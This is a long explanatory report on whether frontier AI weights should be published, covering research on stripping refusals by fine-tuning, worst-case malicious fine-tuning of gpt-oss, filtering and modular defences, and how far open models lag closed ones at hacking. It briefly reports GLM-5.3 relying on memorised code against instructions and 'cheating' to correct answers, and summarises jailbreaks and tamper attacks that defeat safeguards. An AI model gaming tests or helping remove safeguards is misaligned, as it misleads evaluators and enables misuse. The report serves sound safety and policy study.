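Some people outside this exchange go further than Amodei and think developers shouldn't publish the most capable weights at all. Ilya Sutskever came close to this view in 2023 when he called open-sourcing AI unwise. Seger and colleagues made a more careful case that year for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They accepted that open-sourcing had brought substantial benefits for most software. But they wrote that open-sourcing some highly capable models they expected soon "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits", in a passage reproduced by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They concluded that developers should keep such models closed, at least at first.

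Others see openness as a public good that keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 report and now at the Tony Blair Institute, gave this as the clearest argument for open models in an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Her position is consistent, because someone can think that concentrated power is the best reason to publish most models and still think that a few are too dangerous.

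Economists call something a "public good" if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be stopped from using it. Published weights fit this definition well, although the computers needed to run them don't. This also means that attackers can't be stopped from using the weights.

Sacks puts this view in political terms, saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blames the computing power it needs. He says open models only partly ease the problem, because someone still has to pay to train and run them. Masnick is more concerned with which country's models everyone else builds on. He thinks an open-weight model could become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and that American restrictions would guarantee that it came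 from another country.

People who favour openness also disagree with Seger and colleagues about who must produce the evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models "should be permitted by default" and that regulators should restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. Seger and colleagues would have developers withhold a sufficiently capable model because of what it might do. More data won't fully settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether someone would rather risk losing the benefits of a harmless model or publishing a dangerous one that nobody can recall.

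### Four questions of fact

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on things that people can measure. If developers could build safeguards that survived fine-tuning, an open-weight model could pass Amodei's tests, and he and the signatories would have little left to disagree about. The capability lag determines how much time defenders gain to prepare when a developer withholds a model. If open-weight models match closed ones within months, defenders gain only those months. Whether that time is useful depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which may differ between computing and biology. And if open weights don't disperse power, the main reason for accepting their risks is much weaker.

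The table compares the positions on these questions. The last row lists the points that all sides accept or assume.

| Position | Can safeguards last? | How long is the capability lag? | Do attackers or defenders gain more? | Does openness disperse power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter | A large community can develop and improve them | No estimate | Defenders need equal tools and gain from sharing them | Yes, throughout the industry |
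| Amodei | Very hard to apply; new training methods may help | Distillation can bring China within a few months of the US | Attackers at least as likely as defenders, especially in biology | Only partly, because of the cost of computing power |
| Withhold the most capable (Seger and colleagues, 2023) | Users can remove them | No estimate | Some models could enable harm that outweighs the benefits | Yes, but this doesn't justify extreme risks |
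| Open by default (AI Frontiers, Masnick, Sacks) | Developers have no custody of the model after release | Masnick expects distilled models to stay well behind | Regulators should show unacceptable risk before restricting | Yes, and for Sacks this is a main reason for openness |
| **All sides agree** | Nobody can recall published weights | The best closed models are ahead | Both can use open weights | Users get more choice of supplier |

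## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A determined person with the weights can undo any safeguard built so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat the safeguards of any model. The practical aim is therefore to make removing safeguards so difficult that most attackers give up. How difficult it can be depends on the kind of safeguard and the kind of harm.

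### Why refusals come off so easily

A downloaded model comes without its maker's filters, and its trained refusals are easy to remove. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and doesn't erase that knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call refusals and filters "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has". A little more training, this time to answer the requests it was taught to refuse, removes the refusals without removing the knowledge.

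*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller, more specific and more convincing compliance. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a compliant model is of little use if it is no longer capable. Under the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger models in a smaller follow-up were no more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion version to 0.83.

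A convincing answer may be wrong, so these scores measure a model's willingness to comply better than the danger of its answers. They do show that refusals can be weakened with almost no loss of the model's other abilities. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents can weaken the refusals by accident.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Under deliberate attack, four of the five did little or no better than the ordinary version. The fifth, trained with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the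 full-strength attack, however, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

Results like these explain why outsiders distrust the inventors of such defences. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly after it processes a batch of examples. Inventors have often reported that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred.

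The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But someone else can remove them and upload the modified model for others to use. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face with the guardrails deliberately removed, including hundreds derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to hold against the most capable person willing to share a modified version.

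### OpenAI trains gpt-oss to do harm

If users can remove a model's refusals, testing it with them in place reveals little about what an attacker could get from it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

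The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises that involved breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

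| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | one point better on one test, worse on the rest | generally the best, sometimes within the margin of error |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | about equal on average | about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | worse | no comparison |
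| Attacks on simulated networks | both scored 0% without hints | no comparison |

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training barely helped, because the original model had never refused the exercises and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

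OpenAI drew two arguments for release from this. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the worst-case version of gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 or below it, it was probably below the threshold too. The second argument was about marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, when neither could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but wouldn't significantly advance it.

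OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so its comparison probably understated what they could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. This strengthens the second argument.

The test is much weaker evidence about the future. The weights of gpt-oss will never change, but people keep improving the software that runs around a model, and anyone can use 2027 software with a 2025 model. OpenAI used a browser and a terminal for typing commands, which are fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the scores might have been higher with software that helps a model keep track of a long task and delegate parts of it, with specialist hacking tools, or with further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described it as unclear how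 to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, under its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio helped run some of the tests, but OpenAI set the thresholds and made the decision. The shifting baseline is the more serious problem, and Wallace and colleagues raise it themselves. They warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one release making a clear jump. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 had the same weakness. They recommend considering absolute risk as well. By that standard, a developer with a model like Muse Spark, which Meta rated high-risk in 2026 before safeguards were applied, couldn't reuse OpenAI's first argument.

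Even so, this was a much better test than counting refusals, and few developers have published anything like it. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since removing knowledge from a finished model is so difficult, several groups have tried to stop the model from learning it. In the fullest public test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list based on specialist literature. This removed 8–9%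 of the documents in the main stage of training and slightly more in a short final stage. The more elaborate version of the filter, in which a small model reviewed the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filter was crude and removed plenty of harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside the subject. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, which gives no list of answers to choose from, they did about as well as guessing.

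The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid those other defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which O'Brien and colleagues don't claim is a lot of work in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run many thousands. They think the main obstacle is finding good training material. The harmless benchmark and documents used in such experiments cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. Their view is plausible, though nobody has measured how much material an attacker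 would need.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model that has never read about a virus can still understand a paper about it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models used it almost as readily as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, made the passage harder for the model to use. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

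How much this weakness matters depends on where the missing facts are. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find them, a person could search for them directly, so the model adds little. Zuckerberg made the same argument about the internet earlier, and both versions are limited because a capable model can read far more papers than a novice and explain how they fit together. In OpenAI's experiment, the web browser was one of the two main reasons the biology scores rose.

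How much data the filtering removes also matters. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data too, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. A model may be able to learn most of a subject from half the material.

### A challenge to the filtering result

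In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues returned to the *Deep Ignorance* models. They found an adjustment to the weights that takes little compute and keeps a model's answers identical, but changes how quickly it learns from fine-tuning. They then trained the models on questions from a biology benchmark for about 300 steps and tested them on both those questions and held-out ones.

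| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the adjustment | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The advantage of filtering disappeared on the training questions and shrank from about 15 points to 6 on the others. Rosati and colleagues also reversed the adjustment, which made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had read all the dangerous text. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once the adjustment is taken into account.

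That goes a little further than the experiment supports. It covered three runs of a short attack, and a gap remained on questions the models hadn't practised. The filtered model also lacks the knowledge until somebody teaches it, so an attacker still has to find accurate material, however fast the model learns. But the result does weaken the headline figure of 10,000 steps from *Deep Ignorance*. That figure describes how the filtered models responded to one set of attacks, and a developer can't present it as a guarantee against a cleverer attacker.

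### Finer filters and active suppression

*Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, which loses a lot of harmless text and can miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise ordinary page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead. Its experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. To restore a 1.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. With every method tested, larger models took less fine-tuning to restore, relative to the computation used in pretraining.

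In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step to data filtering. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to train the model to predict medical text badly. They measured resistance by how many tokens of medical papers a model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

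| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and unlike the other methods, it became much more effective as the models grew. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or roughly 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, and medical papers are easy to find.

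These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose partly by learning its style, well before it can answer hard questions about the content. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more informative than the totals. They suggest that a developer gains more by intervening during pretraining than afterwards, and that nobody has tried the most promising method on a model close in size to those that worry governments.

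### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering has a commercial drawback because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training a separate model for each kind of customer is too expensive. In the work that Amodei mentioned in July, AE Studio and Anthropic try to produce several models from one training run.

Roland and colleagues add small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. A firm could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories as a hosted service.

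They tested this on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. To see whether the lost knowledge could be restored, they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. The modular and filtered models recovered only part of what they lacked, whereas a model treated with unlearning recovered most of it. The gap between the reduced models and a complete one widened as model size increased, but the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

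The modular method worked better than filtering when labels were missing. In practice nobody can label every document correctly, so Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtered model then learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. The modular model learned them only about as well as an ordinary model does at 60%, apparently because a module that already specialises in virology also learns most of what is in the unlabelled virology papers.

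An attack using half a million tokens is small, and Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. They also haven't tested whether the further training needed to turn a modular model into a chatbot blurs the separation. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. The research is promising, as Amodei said, but no developer can yet rely on it to pass a safety test.

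### Biology, fraud and hacking

The evidence for lasting safeguards is best in biology. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove most of it and still have a useful general model. To restore this knowledge, an attacker has to collect specialist text, judge whether it is accurate and fine-tune the model on it. This probably stops a novice working alone. It won't stop a state laboratory or an experienced virologist, but they need the model's help least. The protection is weakest where the facts are in published papers that a model can look up, and it lasts only until someone with the right expertise restores the knowledge and shares the modified model.

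Fraud, harassment and abuse require almost no rare knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fake one, so the only safeguard in the weights is the model's tendency to refuse. Filtering toxic and harmful text out of the training data doesn't strengthen that tendency much. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered this way, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn to be abusive from ordinary text, but can't learn a laboratory technique that is absent from its training data. For these harms, the safeguards stop a user only until they find a modified copy of the model.

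Hacking is the hardest case because attackers and defenders both need to read code, find the flaw in it and test whether the flaw is real, and much of that skill is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem. The modular experiment doesn't solve it. Its cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, while the rest of the model was trained on more than two billion tokens of ordinary code, so deleting the module leaves most of the model's programming skill. If gpt-oss failed at hacking in OpenAI's tests mainly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, then any developer who fixes those faults to improve it as a programming assistant will also improve its hacking.

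If a model fails a biology test before release, the developer can filter the training data and try again, but this means repeating the pretraining, at great expense, because filtering can't be added to a finished model. If it fails a hacking test, the developer has no known way to publish a version that is still good at programming but can't be used for attacks. The developer can keep the weights private, or wait to release them until defenders have had time to find and fix the flaws that the model would expose.

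## How far behind closed models are open-weight ones?

If a developer withholds the weights of a model that is good at hacking, defenders gain time to fix their software, but only until someone releases an equally good open-weight model. That time depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates of the lag for hacking in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

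### Counting the months

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the closed model whose results it matches, and count the months between the two releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the short hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February, so the lag was four months. The closed model should be among the best of its time, because comparing GLM-5.2 with a newer but weaker one would make the lag look shorter than it is.

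The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one scale. Its method draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have answered different questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which amounts to:

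odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91% chance when its ability is 400 points higher. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

The best closed models can be much more capable than open-weight models that are only a few months behind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, while the open-weight GLM-5.2, released two months later, scored 21.4%. GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind and still score far lower because closed models had improved so much since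 February. Nobody could yet measure the lag behind Mythos Preview itself, since no open-weight model had matched it.

### AISI's July study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, breaking into websites and defeating encryption. Eighteen needed only a technical background, while the eight hardest were meant for people with more than ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

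GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every difficulty level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

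AISI concluded that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. But attackers can choose the best open-weight model, so GLM-5.2's lag matters more for judging the risk.

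AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its setup to get their best performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, which favours expensive models over cheap ones. The table shows AISI's cost estimates at the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
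| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

An attacker could pay for about 45 such tasks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help when the model succeeds at a task only occasionally, but not when the task is beyond it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran the American models with external filters switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

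ExploitBench tests how well models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models used an average of 20 flaws to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, which Kimi K3 did not achieve with any flaw.

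On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Moonshot said that Kimi K3 rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be closer to the truth for general work than for hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from.

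### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 that lacks the hacking safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's figures.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
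| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting them. Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time. GLM-5.3 completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training on longer and more varied tasks. The training included hacking practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. As with Phi-4, later training made an existing model much more capable.

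Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline.

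The delay gave a few defenders a short head start but did little to make the published model safer. Z.ai's systems for screening requests and monitoring the model's work didn't come with the weights, and the model's trained refusals were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular, an outside security company, found much the same. The published model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks Irregular gave it to carry out, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

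### Has GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. CAISI estimated that the model was around four months behind closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the same model is six to seven months behind, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

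The difference of two or three months matters because closed models improved a lot in that time. CAISI's estimate of four months suggests that GLM-5.3 has roughly caught up with the closed models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared and AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months suggests that it has only reached the level of January or February, before that jump and around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

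Tests of cyberattack skills give mixed evidence on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a closed model. In Irregular's tests of longer attacks, which involve moving through a network one machine at a time, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

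GLM-5.3 thus seems closer to the best closed models at attacking a single flaw than at sustaining a long operation. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network.

### Settings and practice

A model's score also depends on how carefully the tester sets up the test. Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, worse than GLM-5.2. The logs showed that the model had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mainly so that the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the tests and lists the other testers' scores, which the table converts to percentages.

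| Tester and setup | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | 54.4% |
| CAISI, best of three attempts at each task | about 61% |

A tester using the original settings would have concluded that Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, was worse at hacking than its old one. With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 32.6%. The institute hadn't rerun Opus 4.8 with new settings, but doing so probably wouldn't have closed the gap. It warned that a model may still be capable of a task it fails under one set of conditions, because attackers can change the tools and instructions.

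Errors like this usually make a model look weaker than it is, but familiarity with the test can make it look stronger. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.3 may have been trained on the fixes, or even on working attacks. In a separate test, Irregular planted new flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes an inserted flaw much easier to spot. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even after Irregular told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily distort estimates of the lag, but it makes scores a poor guide to how well a model would find flaws in software it wasn't trained on.

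Practice on hacking tasks can raise a model's scores without making it equally good at everything else an attacker needs. But the gains are at least partly real. Japan's institute ran the attacks that GLM-5.3 wrote, and on seven of the 41 tasks those attacks let the model run code of its choice. The institute tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser.

Very narrow tests can be misleading too. In July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. His figures come from a test by the security company Semgrep on one type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, but the 32–37% it beat was the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, not Mythos.

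### General ability

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming. CAISI's scores depended heavily on the choice of test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
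| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

The maths and science tests show hardly any lag because every model scores near the top of the scale, though GLM-5.2's maths score fell by 5–10% without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. The gap is largest on the harder tests. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI has never published, so developers can't have trained on its tasks.

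General ability is also a poor guide to hacking ability. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were level in August on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But on ExploitBench, which tests hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was at least 20 percentage points ahead.

### The American open-weight models

The largest American firms' open-weight models used to be closer to the frontier than they are now. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o on Epoch AI's general index, about two months after GPT-4o's release. In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible was roughly level with o3 in biology, or a little below it. OpenAI had released o3 four months earlier.

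Since then, Chinese developers have published the open-weight models that governments worry about most. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which doesn't rule out better Chinese ones, and Meta already had two newer closed models when it published the weights. Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Muse Glimmer weren't meant to compete with Mythos. The lag in hacking that CAISI and Epoch AI measured would have been the same if every American firm had kept its weights private in 2026, because the Chinese model GLM-5.3 determined it.

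### Time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason, and the organisations it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Sivesind, Amodei estimated in May that defenders had perhaps six to 12 months before similar abilities became widely available, but they had about three months if GLM-5.3 really is close to Mythos Preview.

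Most defenders couldn't fully use even that time. Only about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's restricted models, and in June the American government shut down Mythos 5 for two weeks. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write, test and install a fix. Google can update Chrome within days, but many security cameras and building control systems rarely receive updates. An extra month or two of lag makes little difference to their owners unless they use it to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

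Testing also takes up some of the time. On 2 October Japan's institute reported that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for more than five weeks. It published its GLM-5.3 results on 30 October. CAISI was faster, but its assessment still came out 23 days after the weights. Kimi K3's testers were able to publish their findings before anyone could download the model, because Moonshot offered it as a service first.

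## How much misuse do open weights add?

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, and users can train away their refusals. This isn't enough to judge how much harm a release causes, because someone who misuses a downloaded model might have managed just as well with a search engine, older software or a closed service. Only the extra harm, or marginal risk, counts against publishing. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all defended releases by arguing that this risk was small.

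### A framework in six steps

The most thorough method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security. The 25 authors include people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which publish models. Phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into handing over money or passwords, shows how the steps work:

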